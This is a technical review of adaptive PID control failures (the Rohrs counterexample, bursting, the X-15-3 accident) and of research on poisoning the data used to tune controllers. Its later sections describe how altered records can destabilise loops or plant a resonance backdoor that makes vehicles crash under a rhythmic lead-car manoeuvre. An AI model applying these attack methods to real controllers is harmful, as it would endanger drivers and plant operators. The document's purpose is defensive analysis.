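| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable within 72 s |
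| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | unstable within 560 s |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | unstable within 1,120 s |
| 2.0, on a less damped plant | $0.1\sin 8t$ | unstable within 560 s |

The failures at 16.1 radians per second have a different cause. At that frequency, the controlled plant delays a swing by half a cycle (180 degrees), so the tuner's changes reinforce the swing they should oppose. With the oscillating setpoint, the output diverged while both gains were still well within the stable range given by linear analysis. The cart in the earlier example failed in a similar way. At 8 radians per second, the delay is only 133 degrees, and the oscillating setpoint did no visible harm.

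All of this evidence comes from simulation and approximate analysis, and some of the group's earlier simulation results contained errors, which they corrected after two colleagues pointed them out. The 1983 version by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, said that the existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 version accepts these algorithms where something else guarantees stability, possibly a switch to a known backup controller.

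### Drift in a quiet loop

Karl Johan Åström, whose self-tuning regulator was among the algorithms the 1985 paper criticized, offered another explanation in a commentary printed with it. A constant setpoint provides enough information to determine only one gain, but the tuner was adjusting two. In the counterexample, any pair with $k_r = g + 0.5$ holds the output exactly at a constant setpoint. Because all these pairs produce the same measurements, even a small disturbance can push the gains along this line until they reach an unstable pair.

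The same ambiguity causes bursting, in which a loop runs quietly for a long time, breaks into oscillation, and then recovers without help. It can happen when a tuner fits a model to the plant and computes the gains from the model. Suppose a plant follows

$$y_{k+1} = 0.9\,y_k + 0.1\,u_k,$$

and the tuner estimates the two coefficients, $a$ and $b$, from recent measurements. The controller sends the steady command that holds the setpoint, plus a correction of $K$ times the error. The tuner chooses $K=(a-0.5)/b$, so that each deviation should halve from one sample to the next. With the correct coefficients, $K$ is 4.

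When the plant rests at an output of 1 with a command of 1, the measurements show only that $a+b=1$. Estimates of 0.98 and 0.02 fit them as well as 0.9 and 0.1 do, so noise can move the estimates along this line without any visible effect on the output. The gain changes greatly, though:

- At $a=0.95$, $K$ is 9, and the real loop removes a deviation in a single sample, faster than the designer intended.
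- At $a=0.975$, $K$ is 19, and deviations swing back and forth without shrinking.
- At $a=0.98$, $K$ is 24, and each swing is one and a half times as large as the one before.

The oscillation then provides the missing equation, $a-24b=-1.5$, which together with $a+b=1$ gives the correct values again. The tuner returns $K$ to 4, the oscillation dies away, and the drift can start over. An engineer who inspects the loop after a burst may therefore find nothing wrong with its gains.

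*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) constructs a burst of this general kind for a wide class of estimation methods when the signals vary too little. It also derives a lower bound on the methods' worst-case performance under perturbations, so no method in the class can remove the problem entirely.

### Dead zones, leakage and test signals

A dead zone stops the tuner whenever the error is smaller than a threshold. In the counterexample with the constant disturbance of 3, a threshold of 0.5 would stop the drift at $g=2.5$, far below the limit of 17. However, the tuner then does not correct for real errors of up to 0.5. The threshold must also exceed the error that the disturbance causes, which can be larger than the disturbance itself. With the starting gains, for example, the feedback amplifies a disturbance of 0.5 at 8 radians per second to about 0.55, so a tuner with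 a threshold of 0.5 would keep adjusting.

Leakage pulls each gain back toward a preset value $g_0$. The rule for the same case becomes

$$\dot g = y^2 - \sigma(g-g_0),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the pull. With $\sigma=0.01$ and $g_0=0.65$, the gain stops rising at about 6. This protection is limited too, because a constant disturbance larger than about 14 would still push the gain past 17. Leakage also keeps pulling when the tuner has found better gains than $g_0$, so it can make a healthy loop less accurate.

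Both methods thus depend on an assumption about how large a disturbance can be. Filtering the measurements does not replace either method. According to Rohrs and colleagues, low-pass filters on the output or the error do not remove the basic instability, and a disturbance weakened by a filter still causes it, but takes longer.

A third remedy is to vary the setpoint or command enough for the measurements to determine all the gains, which is called excitation. A sine wave can determine two gains. Åström specifies that the excitation must be slow enough to avoid the unmodelled fast dynamics and large enough to outweigh noise and high-frequency inputs. Variation alone is not enough, because the fast sine wave that destabilised the counterexample would pass the usual test for sufficient excitation. In a working plant, test signals also disturb the product. Åström's alternative follows his rule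 "don't fit a model to bad data": monitor the excitation and switch the tuner off when the excitation is too weak.

Designers can also restrict the gains to a verified set. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use such a restriction in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to make the controller robust to unmodelled dynamics when the plant is linear and the controller can measure all its internal states.

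### How realistic was the counterexample?

Critics had good reasons to call the conditions artificial. A setpoint that swings 2.6 times a second makes little sense for a loop designed to respond in a third of a second, and Rohrs and colleagues chose its large amplitude so that the failure would fit into a reasonable simulation time. The simulations also had no limits on the gains and no supervisor to switch the tuner off. Anderson describes the example as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, a much larger claim than these simulations can support. A later review, Anderson and Dehghani's *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control*, reports that researchers now understand bursting and the counterexample and have ways to mitigate them.

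The objection is weaker against the runs with a constant setpoint and a small disturbance. Rohrs and colleagues point to the 60-hertz hum of the electricity supply as a disturbance that no plant can fully escape, and a constant sensor offset is equally ordinary. *L1 adaptive control*, which presents a later family of adaptive controllers, also uses the example as one of two benchmarks for trading robustness against performance. The rarity of a signal offers little protection when measurements are manipulated, since an attacker may choose that signal on purpose.

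### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. It was the only one of the three X-15s with an adaptive flight controller, the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the first and only loss of crew in an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive controller. A single accident shows what can go wrong but is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

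The MH-96 adjusted the gains that set how strongly the aircraft's control surfaces responded to errors in its rotation rates. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, a filter picked out the part of the controller's output near 0.5 hertz, where the designers expected instability to appear. The MH-96 lowered the gain when oscillation in that band exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise. The gain therefore stayed as close to the stability limit as the rule allowed.

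On most flights this worked well. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest. But the rule allowed the gain to rise whenever there was no oscillation. NASA Flight Research Center's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* reports that dynamic pressure, the force of the oncoming air per unit of area, ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. Near the top of a flight the control surfaces have almost no air to push against, so a high gain may cause no oscillation until the aircraft returns to denser air.

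According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the accident began with an electrical fault in an onboard experiment, which spread into the guidance and control systems. At 85,000 feet the fault slightly degraded control, and Adams switched to backups. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre then went further than intended, and the heading began to drift. At the peak altitude of 266,000 feet, the aircraft pointed 15 degrees to the right of its path. The drift continued, and the aircraft entered a spin at Mach 5.

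The pilot's knowledge and actions were a separate cause. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* examines failures of power, flight control and instruments, their effect on Adams's decisions, and oversights in cockpit interface design. Those failures contributed to the loss of control before the final oscillation began.

The adaptive gain mattered most after Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, in an inverted dive. The MH-96 then entered a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet under accelerations of 15 g vertically and 8 g laterally. The tuner did not start the accident, but its oscillation removed a remaining chance to survive it. It is uncertain whether Adams would have pulled out of the dive with fixed gains.

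Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the flight in simulation from published aerodynamic data and the radio transcript. They modelled the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, departed from its path, spun and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one had. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not rock its wings excessively during the wing-rocking manoeuvre, and it never recovered from the spin. The 80 percent loss is also an assumption, so the simulation shows that such a fault is enough to cause a similar crash but does not establish what happened in 1967.

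A modern replacement withstood the same simulated fault. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) describes the design, which schedules its gains by flight condition and accounts for the limited travel of the control surfaces. The conference paper claims that all 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with today's controllers. One simulated fault is weak evidence for that, particularly as the simulation leaves out the pilot's instruments and decisions. NASA still planned an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket, and that controller borrows concepts from the X-15's.

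### From adaptive control to frozen networks

Some of these failures cannot occur in a network with frozen weights, because it no longer learns. If the network has no memory and outputs the gains directly, the same measurements always produce the same gains. A constant sensor offset then shifts the gains by an amount that depends on the network's sensitivity, and the shift does not grow with time. The slow drift in the Rohrs counterexample requires a mechanism that accumulates errors, and bursting requires a tuner that keeps re-estimating the plant. Dead zones and leakage in a learning rule therefore matter only for networks that learn in service, including those that retrain occasionally on recent records.

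The effects of an offset can accumulate even when the network's weights are frozen. Wu and Yu's second network adjusts the current gains at each step, so a constant offset can keep pushing them in the same direction. Leakage or a dead zone on the gains may therefore be useful for this design and for networks with internal memory.

Other failures need no learning. The MH-96 adjusted its gain by a fixed rule. A frozen network trained to minimise tracking error could acquire a similar rule and raise the gain whenever the measurements vary little. If the training simulation omits a fast lag, the network can also learn gains that are stable only in the simulation, and freezing its weights preserves the mistake. Any tuner that changes gains quickly risks the kind of instability seen at 16.1 radians per second.

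Anderson discusses another problem that affects even a tuner that runs only once. A model fitted to a plant is valid only for a limited range of controllers, because new gains can excite behaviour that the old ones did not. A tuner may fit the recorded data very well and still compute much higher gains that destabilise the plant as soon as an engineer installs them. Raising the gains in small steps and measuring again after each one reduces this risk, provided the measurements are accurate.

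## Tampering with the data a controller is tuned on

Data poisoning alters the records before a tuner computes gains from them. The tuner works as designed, but its gains suit the false records instead of the plant. A backdoor is a hidden weakness planted this way. The controller behaves normally until a particular signal appears, then becomes dangerous.

In the heated-pipe example, a faulty sensor's errors during tuning and operation cancelled each other. When the tuning records are poisoned, the gains are wrong but the sensors read correctly once the loop is running, so nothing cancels the error.

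### Who could alter the records

Tuning data pass through loggers, networks and storage before a tuner uses them. An attacker who can reach the data at any of these points does not need access to the running controller. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) considers a carmaker's supply chain, where an attacker might compromise the data loggers of a test fleet or corrupt data from a supplier or a shared repository. *Adversarial Destabilization Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control* (Sasahara, 2025) also mentions interception on a network and malware on a logging device.

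Poisoning matters most when the attacker, such as a dishonest data supplier, can reach the data but not the controller. If the tuner runs only once, a single altered record affects the loop until somebody retunes it.

All the evidence comes from researchers who attacked their own simulations and laboratory robots. Burbano and colleagues call their attack theoretical, though they have begun sending a report on it to carmakers, developers of self-driving software and regulators.

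### The first experiments

In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) present what they believe is the first analysis of data poisoning in data-driven control. They study direct methods, which compute the controller from recorded data without first modeling the plant. Their main example is Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning (VRFT), which can set PID gains.

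In VRFT, the designer specifies how the finished loop should respond to its setpoint. For each recorded output, the method works backwards to the setpoint that would have produced it in such a loop. Subtracting the output from this imaginary setpoint gives the error $e_t$ that the controller would have seen. The tuner then looks for the gains $\theta$ that best turn those errors into the recorded commands $u_t$, by minimising

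$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\bigl(u_t-K_\theta e_t\bigr)^2,$$

where $K_\theta e_t$ is the command that a controller with gains $\theta$ would have sent. The gains depend on both halves of the record, the measurements and the commands, and an attacker might alter either.

In the study, the attacker knew what the tuner was minimising and could read and change the whole record, but did not know the plant. The plant was a simulated flexible transmission, a mechanism that tends to vibrate. The controller had six adjustable numbers instead of PID's three, and the record held 512 samples, or about 26 seconds. Russo and Proutiere tried two test signals, a random one and a step up and down, and ran 512 simulations for each setting.

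| Change to recorded commands | Change to recorded measurements | Unstable loops, random test signal | Unstable loops, step test signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 75.2% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 1% | 0% | 47.1% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 88.9% | 1.6% |

The percentages in the first two columns are the overall size of the change relative to the overall size of the record. Random noise 20 percent as large as the commands did little harm, so the damage depended on the pattern of the changes as well as their size.

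When the attacker altered only the measurements, at most 0.2 percent of loops became unstable at any setting. This is the relevant case for a sensor attack, because the engineer issues the commands in a tuning experiment and can compare the record with a separate copy. The result is not a worst case, because the attacker was trying to make the tuner's fit as bad as possible rather than to make the loop unstable. That probably explains why larger changes sometimes destabilised fewer loops in the step experiment.

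Russo and Proutiere also derive a limit on how far poisoned data can move the controller's parameters. The limit is lower for controllers with fewer parameters, which would favour PID, and for test signals that reveal more about the plant. The limit as printed is not safe to rely on, because if a tuner fits one gain to one reading, halving the reading doubles the gain, which is twice the increase the limit allows. In the simulations, the more informative random signal also led to the largest share of unstable loops.

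### Poisoned PID data in a building

In *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021) used VRFT to tune an ordinary three-gain PID controller. The controller regulated the ventilation airflow in a detailed simulation of a real apartment in Stockholm, with a temperature reading every nine minutes.

Even with clean data, the controllers' performance depended on the experiment used to tune them. With a well-chosen test signal, all of them held the room near 21 degrees for two simulated weeks, with a typical error of about 0.13 degrees. With only 100 samples and a signal that often required more airflow than the system could supply, 16 percent of the controllers failed the researchers' quality criterion, and six of the 50 had a typical error of about 5 degrees.

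The attacker in this study could alter both commands and measurements and knew the response the designer wanted. Russo and colleagues report that a subtle change to the data can significantly worsen the controller's performance. They also caution that an attack of this type may leave the loop stable, or hardly affect it. An engineer who found a badly tuned controller could easily blame a poorly planned experiment, since clean data from a poor experiment can worsen performance just as much.

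### Small changes by an attacker who knows everything

Sasahara tried to make control loops unstable with the smallest possible changes to the recorded data. The controllers were linear-quadratic regulators (LQRs), which minimise a weighted sum of squared deviation and control effort. An LQR multiplies measurements of all the plant's internal states by fixed gains, whereas a PID controller uses only one measured output. A direct data-driven method computed the LQR gains from the recorded data.

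The attacker had the exact clean data, the tuning method and a perfect model of the plant, and could alter commands as well as measurements. The six simulated plants were a motor, a vehicle suspension, an inverted pendulum, an aircraft's pitch, a ball on a beam and three connected tanks.

In the tank example, changing the data by 0.1 to 0.5 percent of its amplitude was enough to make the loop unstable. On a plot, the altered record looked almost identical to the original. The effect shows in the loop's poles, the factors by which different patterns of deviation are multiplied at each sample. A loop is stable if all its poles are smaller than 1 in size.

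| | Largest pole | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks without a controller | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Controller tuned on clean data | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Controller tuned on altered data | 1.0016 | 0.4723 | 0.1550 |

When tuned on clean data, the controller removed almost all of a deviation within one 0.1-second sample. After it was tuned on altered data, deviations doubled about every 43 seconds. This was worse than having no controller, since the tanks would have settled on their own. The loop's largest pole is barely above 1 because the search for harmful changes stopped once the loop became unstable, so the example does not show how much worse the loop could have become.

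The conditions favoured the attacker in other ways. The record had no noise and at most a dozen samples, covering little more than a second. The tuning method has a setting that makes it less sensitive to errors in the record, but that setting was very weak in this example. Sasahara did not test whether a tank controller tuned on hours of noisy data would be safer.

Sasahara compared calculated changes with random errors on the six plants, running 20 trials at each size of change. Calculated changes needed to be only about a tenth the size of random ones to destabilise a similar share of loops for the motor, pendulum, ball and tanks, and about a hundredth the size for the suspension and the aircraft.

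The attacker lost much of this advantage without the exact record. In these trials, the attacker simulated a substitute record from the true plant model and calculated the changes from that. The changes then had to be 10 to 100 times larger to succeed as often, although in most cases they still did more harm than random errors. If the same factor applied to the tank example, the changes would be between 1 and 50 percent of the data's amplitude. Even this weaker attacker knew the plant's exact dynamics, which few outsiders would.

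### A guarantee that needs a strange plant

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about an attacker who knows neither the plant nor the tuning method. The attacker can read all the recorded data and replace the measurements, but does not change the commands.

The theorem assumes that the plant is linear, that sensors measure all its internal states, and that the test commands vary enough to reveal its full behaviour. It also assumes that the engineer chooses fixed gains that would stabilise the plant described by the false record. Under these assumptions, the attacker can always find a false record for which every such choice of gains makes the real plant unstable.

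The proof compares the real plant with the apparent plant that the false record describes. For any gains, each pole of the apparent loop differs from a pole of the real loop by the same fixed shift. The engineer chooses gains that keep every apparent pole below 1 in magnitude. On a number line, the apparent poles would lie between −1 and 1, a range 2 wide, so a shift of 2 or more puts every pole of the real loop outside that range.

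An engineer would find the apparent plant very strange. Suppose that, with the valve left alone, any deviation in a tank's level shrinks by 3 percent from one sample to the next, so the pole is 0.97. Shifting the pole by 2 in either direction gives behaviour that no tank shows. A shift of −2 gives a pole of −1.03, so in the false record a level 10 centimetres too high would be 10.3 centimetres too low one sample later, then 10.6 centimetres too high, with the swings continuing to grow. A shift of +2 gives a pole of 2.97, so the deviation would almost triple at each sample and, at ten samples a second, grow more than 50,000-fold in a second.

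The gains would also look wrong. With proportional control, only a negative gain can stabilise the apparent tank with a pole of −1.03, so the controller would let in more water when the level was already too high. For the tank with a pole of 2.97, the gain would have the right sign, but each correction would be about two to four times the deviation.

Digge and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated batch reactor with a record of 15 samples. The tuning program accepted the false data and returned gains that destabilised the real reactor, with and without measurement noise. But after a few samples, the false measurements were much larger than the true ones. According to the published plant equations, one pattern of deviation that actually shrinks by 58 percent per sample would appear to grow by 58 percent per sample and reverse direction each time.

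The paper describes the attack as hard to detect because the entire false record can be consistent with a linear plant. Such a record would pass an automated check that tests only for consistency, but it would not convince a person who knows roughly how the reactor behaves. The danger is greatest in an automated system that turns records into gains without anyone plotting the data or fitting a model. Direct data-driven control is attractive partly because it doesn't require a model, but skipping that step also removes a chance to notice that the data describe an implausible plant.

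Digge and colleagues also prove that a shift smaller than 2 cannot defeat every possible controller. Such a shift might still defeat the controller that a particular tuning method chooses. They suggest that an attacker with some knowledge of the expected loop could succeed with much smaller changes, but leave this for future research.

### BADControl: amplification at one frequency

If a backdoor made the controller unstable, the engineer would probably notice in the first trial and discard the controller. Burbano and colleagues therefore had their attack reject any change to the data that made the loop unstable. They aimed for a controller that strongly amplifies disturbances at one frequency.

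The difference matters for both testing and operation. Unlike an unstable loop, a loop with such a backdoor settles after a bump, and the car drives normally in steady traffic. Repeated pushes at the right rhythm make the loop swing much further than it should, but it settles again when they stop. This is the resonance described earlier, but created on purpose.

The attacker could alter some of the recorded commands and measurements, and had a model of the vehicle built from its recorded behaviour. Later, the attacker also had to supply the rhythm from outside, for example by driving another car nearby. The paper covers PID controllers tuned with VRFT, as in the earlier studies, and LQR controllers. Most tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator.

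| Function and controller | Peak amplification after poisoning | Result with a clean controller | Result with a poisoned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 times | no crashes | crashes in 33% of gentler and 100% of harder manoeuvres |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 times | no crashes | crashes in 78% of gentler and 100% of harder manoeuvres |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 times | car just touches the line | 62% of the car's width crosses the line |
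| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 times | car just touches the line | 43% of the car's width crosses the line |

In the simulated cruise control attack, the attacker drives in front, followed by a car with a clean cruise controller and then the victim. The attacker speeds up and slows down rhythmically, the middle car copies the movement, and the victim overreacts and hits the middle car. The attacker's car is not involved in the crash. The simulations used speeds of 72, 88 and 104 kilometres per hour and gaps of 15 and 20 metres.

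The 100 percent crash rate in the abstract applies only to the harder manoeuvres, with peak accelerations of 3.5 to 5 metres per second squared. With peaks between 0.5 and 3, the poisoned PID controller crashed in one case out of three. The comparison with clean controllers is still convincing, since they completed the same manoeuvres without a crash.

In one LQR example, the attacker repeated a cycle of braking and accelerating about every 11 seconds. The victim was still braking when the attacker began to accelerate, and still accelerating when the attacker braked again. The victim reached 100 kilometres per hour in traffic that had been travelling at 72, and hit the car ahead with a speed difference of 19 kilometres per hour. The crash came soon after the first full cycle.

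The manoeuvre did not have to be exact. When the researchers added random errors to the attacker's acceleration, the number of crashes stayed the same with errors of up to 0.6 metres per second squared, and about 60 percent of the crashes remained with errors of up to 1. Ordinary traffic surging at a similar rhythm might therefore trigger the same response.

The PID controller's peak amplification of 1.5 seems small for such a large effect on crashes. This may be partly because a slightly larger swing can turn a near miss into a collision. Burbano and colleagues do not give the clean PID controllers' peaks, so it is impossible to tell how much of the amplification came from the poisoning. The simulated victims also had no separate system for avoiding a collision, such as emergency braking.

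In the lane-keeping experiment, the attacker places patches on the road at regular intervals so that the car's estimate of the lane centre swings from side to side. The researchers found the strength of disturbance at which a clean car just touches the lane line, then applied the same disturbance to the poisoned car. The clean car's result was 0 percent because the disturbance was chosen this way, and a slightly stronger one would have pushed it over the line as well.

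The distances are more informative. The clean car strayed 0.76 metres from the centre of the lane. The reported percentages and the car's width of 2.09 metres imply that the poisoned PID car strayed about 2.05 metres and the poisoned LQR car about 1.65. Poisoning made the swings 2.7 and 2.2 times as wide, roughly in line with the amplification in the table.

These effects needed only small changes to the record. For the LQR lane-keeping controller, changing a tenth of the data points by at most 0.1 percent of the largest value gave a peak amplification of 2.5. When the attacker could change every point within the same limit, the peak rose to 5. However, the paper is inconsistent about this controller, since its table of main results lists a peak of 1.9 for it and 2.5 for the PID controller.

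In a laboratory test, one small robotic vehicle followed another at 1 metre per second, with gaps of 0.7 to 1.5 metres. The front robot varied its speed, and the rear one used either a clean or a poisoned controller. With the poisoned controller, the robots collided in half of the runs when the speed varied by 0.25 metres per second, and in all of them when it varied by 0.5 or 0.75. With the clean controller, they never collided.

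The robot trials show that the amplification still occurs with real sensors, motors and delays. They are weaker evidence about PID controllers, because the paper does not state which type of controller the robots used. The researchers also created and installed the controller themselves, so the trials did not test whether an attacker could get poisoned data into a company's tuning process.

The researchers then looked for the weakness with Acero, a program that searches for driving manoeuvres that cause crashes. Acero controlled the attacker's car and ran for more than 15 hours on each poisoned cruise controller. In 30 runs per controller, it found one crash with PID and none with LQR.

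Acero failed because at each step it chooses the action that most reduces the time to a collision, but the harmful manoeuvre has to increase that time before cutting it sharply. Many hours of searching for crashes can therefore miss a resonance, though the resonance may not be hard to find with a different test. Varying the lead car's speed at one frequency after another would test directly for the property that the poisoning creates, and Burbano and colleagues measured their own success with a calculation of this kind.

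The LQR cruise controller, with a peak of 5.2, would stand out in such a test, but an engineer might well accept the PID cruise controller's amplification of 1.5. Skogestad and Grimholt's usual upper bound for the sensitivity peak is 2, although that peak describes a different path through the loop.

### What the LQR results mean for PID

The LQR studies suggest that when a program calculates gains from recorded data, carefully chosen errors can move those gains much further than random errors of the same size. This also applies to PID. Russo and Proutiere found the same effect with VRFT, a method that is also used to tune PID controllers.

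The percentages for the three-tank LQR do not carry over to PID controllers. The LQR has a gain for every combination of state and actuator, and its designer set very aggressive targets. A PID controller has three gains and uses one output, so an attacker has fewer gains to corrupt. But it also receives less information about the plant, and its loop may already have been closer to instability before the attack. In BADControl, poisoning amplified disturbances more with LQR in cruise control and more with PID in lane keeping, so the comparison does not show which controller is more vulnerable in general.

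The evidence on poisoning three-gain PID controllers is narrower than the headline results suggest. The apartment study reports worse temperature control, and Burbano and colleagues deliberately kept their PID loops stable. The clearest cases of instability involve LQR or the six-parameter controller on the flexible transmission. The LQR results also come from a small group of researchers. Sasahara co-wrote both studies that found strong effects from very small changes, and the two studies use closely related methods to calculate them.

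These studies are also weaker evidence about false sensor readings than they first appear. In every case where small changes had a strong effect, the attacker could alter the recorded commands as well as the measurements. When Russo and Proutiere left the commands unchanged, the loops almost always stayed stable. Digge and colleagues destabilised the plant with false measurements alone, but the measurements had to describe an impossible plant. Small changes to measurements alone may still destabilise a loop, particularly if the attacker aims directly at instability, but none of the five papers demonstrates this.

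### What is missing for neural tuners

None of the five studies tested a neural network that chooses PID gains. VRFT can be extended to neural-network controllers, which Russo and colleagues leave for future work, but such a controller would replace the PID controller instead of tuning it.

A poisoned neural tuner could be harder to inspect than the single set of gains VRFT produces, which an engineer can read and test before using. A network produces a rule for choosing gains, and the rule could give good gains in every test but bad ones when a particular pattern appears in the measurements. Three fixed gains cannot store a pattern, which is why the backdoor in BADControl had to be a resonance. Burbano and colleagues cite earlier work that planted pattern-triggered backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents, including some that controlled traffic. Ma and Zhang's tuner and Wu and Yu's second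 network also learn by reinforcement, so they could plausibly have a similar weakness, although the PID law and any limits on the gains would restrict its effect.

Some neural tuners may be less exposed to this tampering. Günther and colleagues trained their network on data computed from the plants' equations rather than on sensor records, so an attacker would have had to alter the simulation or its output. Wu and Yu's first network learned from 232 virtual robots, and a few false examples might affect only the gains for robots similar to those in the examples.

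The size of the change needed is also unknown. VRFT computes its gains from the record with a formula, so researchers can calculate how each altered data point changes them. A network's gains come from a long training process on the record, which may average out a small alteration or preserve its effect in a small part of the operating range. To find out, researchers would have to train the same tuner on clean and altered records and compare the gains it produces over the whole range, including conditions that ordinary tests rarely reach.

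## Tampering while the loop is running

### Two effects of one false reading

In any PID loop, a false measurement changes the error in the PID law, so the actuator immediately responds wrongly. If a tuner is connected, the false measurement also reaches the tuner, which may then choose gains that do not suit the real plant. The effect of those gains can continue after the false measurement ends.

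Suppose the heated pipe has a tuner that re-estimates the plant from time to time, and a fault makes the thermometer show only 55 percent of every temperature change. The direct effect is that when an operator asks for water 10 degrees warmer, the loop warms it by 18 degrees. The plant also appears to respond about half as strongly as before, so the tuner raises $K_p$ from 2.5 to 4.55. The loop's gain margin stays at 3.14 because the increase in $K_p$ offsets the reduced sensor readings.

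When someone then repairs the thermometer, the water starts to return to the right temperature, but $K_p$ stays at 4.55 and the gain margin drops to 1.73 until the tuner makes its next estimate. The loop is therefore less safe just after the repair than during the fault. An engineer who repairs a sensor should also reset the gains to the values in use before it failed.

How long the wrong gains last depends on how the tuner sets them.

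| How the tuner sets the gains | When the gains recover after the readings do |
|---|---|
| Once, before it is disconnected | Live readings never affect them |
| A frozen network without memory outputs them at every sample | At the next sample |
| The controller averages the tuner's recent outputs, as in Ma and Zhang's design | When the false outputs have dropped out of the average |
| The tuner adds a change to the current gains, as in Wu and Yu's second stage | When later changes have moved them back, if they do |
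| Occasionally, from a recorded episode | After the next episode with correct readings |
| By a rule that it keeps learning in service | Possibly not until someone resets or retrains it |

Even a network that recovers at the next sample does not immediately return to its earlier gains, because the false reading has already displaced the plant and the network responds to the genuine readings of that displacement.

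A delay in updating the gains can itself be a hazard. *Data-driven Control Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) studies a controller that recomputes its gains from data during operation. Just after conditions change, the controller still uses gains computed for the previous conditions, and the plant may diverge if this happens often. Under the paper's assumptions, the recomputed gains stabilise the plant if the attack is weak enough. This controller is not a neural PID tuner, but any tuner that works from past data has a similar delay.

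Someone who can write to the controller does not need to falsify measurements. *Sound and Complete Runtime Security Monitor for Application Software* (2016) illustrates both kinds of tampering with a PID-controlled water tank. If the level sensor reads too low, the controller still calculates correctly, but from a false level. If someone changes a gain, the controller calculates the wrong command even when the reading is accurate. When a tuner adjusts the gains during operation, a false reading can cause both errors at once.

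### Reinforcement-learning tuners under false measurements

The closest experiment to the case in question comes from Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*. They simulated PID controllers whose gains a reinforcement-learning tuner changes at every sample, and exposed them to false measurements and loss of communication. The plant is a single lag, like the heated pipe without its dead time:

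$$x_{k+1} - x_k = \frac{T_s}{\tau}\,\bigl(K u_k - x_k\bigr),$$

where $T_s$ is the sampling interval, $K$ is the plant's gain and the time constant $\tau$ varies around an average. The simulated communication link was already poor before any attack. It added noise, lost some readings, delayed others by up to two samples, and after a set time introduced a slow sensor drift.

The attacks were a steadily growing bias, stronger noise, and a frozen reading that represented lost communication. All three were generic disturbances that a failing sensor or a bad connection could also cause. None exploited the tuner's network, its gains or how it had learned, so the results do not show what a signal designed against the tuner could do.

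The tuner reads the plant's output, the setpoint, the error, the last command, its own current gains and the time since the episode began. It then adds a change to each gain and clamps the result to fixed limits. False readings can therefore leave the gains shifted even after the readings return to normal, although Garcés and colleagues did not measure this effect separately. They intend the limits to keep the loop safe, but they do not report the limits or show that the loop is stable for every combination of gains within them.

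They trained the tuner with two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much the tuner's behaviour can change in one round of learning. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns a single gain change for each situation and is more sensitive to noise and to the choice of reward. They tried four rewards with each algorithm, all with the same penalties for large commands and abrupt command changes.

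| Reward | How it scores the error $e_k$ | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov | rewards a fall in $e_k^2+\lambda I_k^2$, where $I_k$ is the accumulated error | most stable and resilient, low error |
| Exponential | penalty that grows exponentially with the size of the error | close behind, a compromise between accuracy and resilience |
| Progressive | rewards a fall in $e_k^2$ | fast convergence, but less resilient to noise and delay, especially with DDPG |
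| Linear | penalty in proportion to the size of the error | slower recovery and a larger lasting error |

PPO gave more consistent results than DDPG. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to adjust a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the plant to plan several steps ahead. That combination was more resilient than the PID controllers but took longer to train.

The ranking of the rewards is hard to explain from their formulas alone. When the Lyapunov and progressive rewards are summed over an episode, most of the terms cancel, and if late rewards count nearly as much as early ones, little remains but the difference between the start and the end. Apart from the penalties on the command, the rewards then barely penalize swings in between. Both rewards have this weakness, so the Lyapunov reward probably did better because it includes the accumulated error.

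The resilience scores need even more caution. One of them, adaptive capacity, compares the mean squared error before an attack with the error after recovery:

$$\text{AdC} = \min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{0,\ 1-\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{post}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{pre}}}\right\}\right\}.$$

A controller that returns to its earlier accuracy has equal errors before and after the attack, so it scores 0, the same as one that never recovers. To score 0.9, its mean squared error after the attack must be a tenth of what it was before. That could happen if the period before the attack included large start-up errors, but then the score would have little to do with the attack.

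The other defined measure, margin to manoeuvre, is the remaining distance to an upper operating limit as a fraction of the permitted range. It is 1 at the lower limit, although for a room temperature or a tank level that limit could be just as dangerous as the upper one. The results also refer to a third resilience measure, ReI, without defining it. Garcés and colleagues present their scores as radar charts and rank the designs in words, but give no table of values to show how much better one reward is than another.

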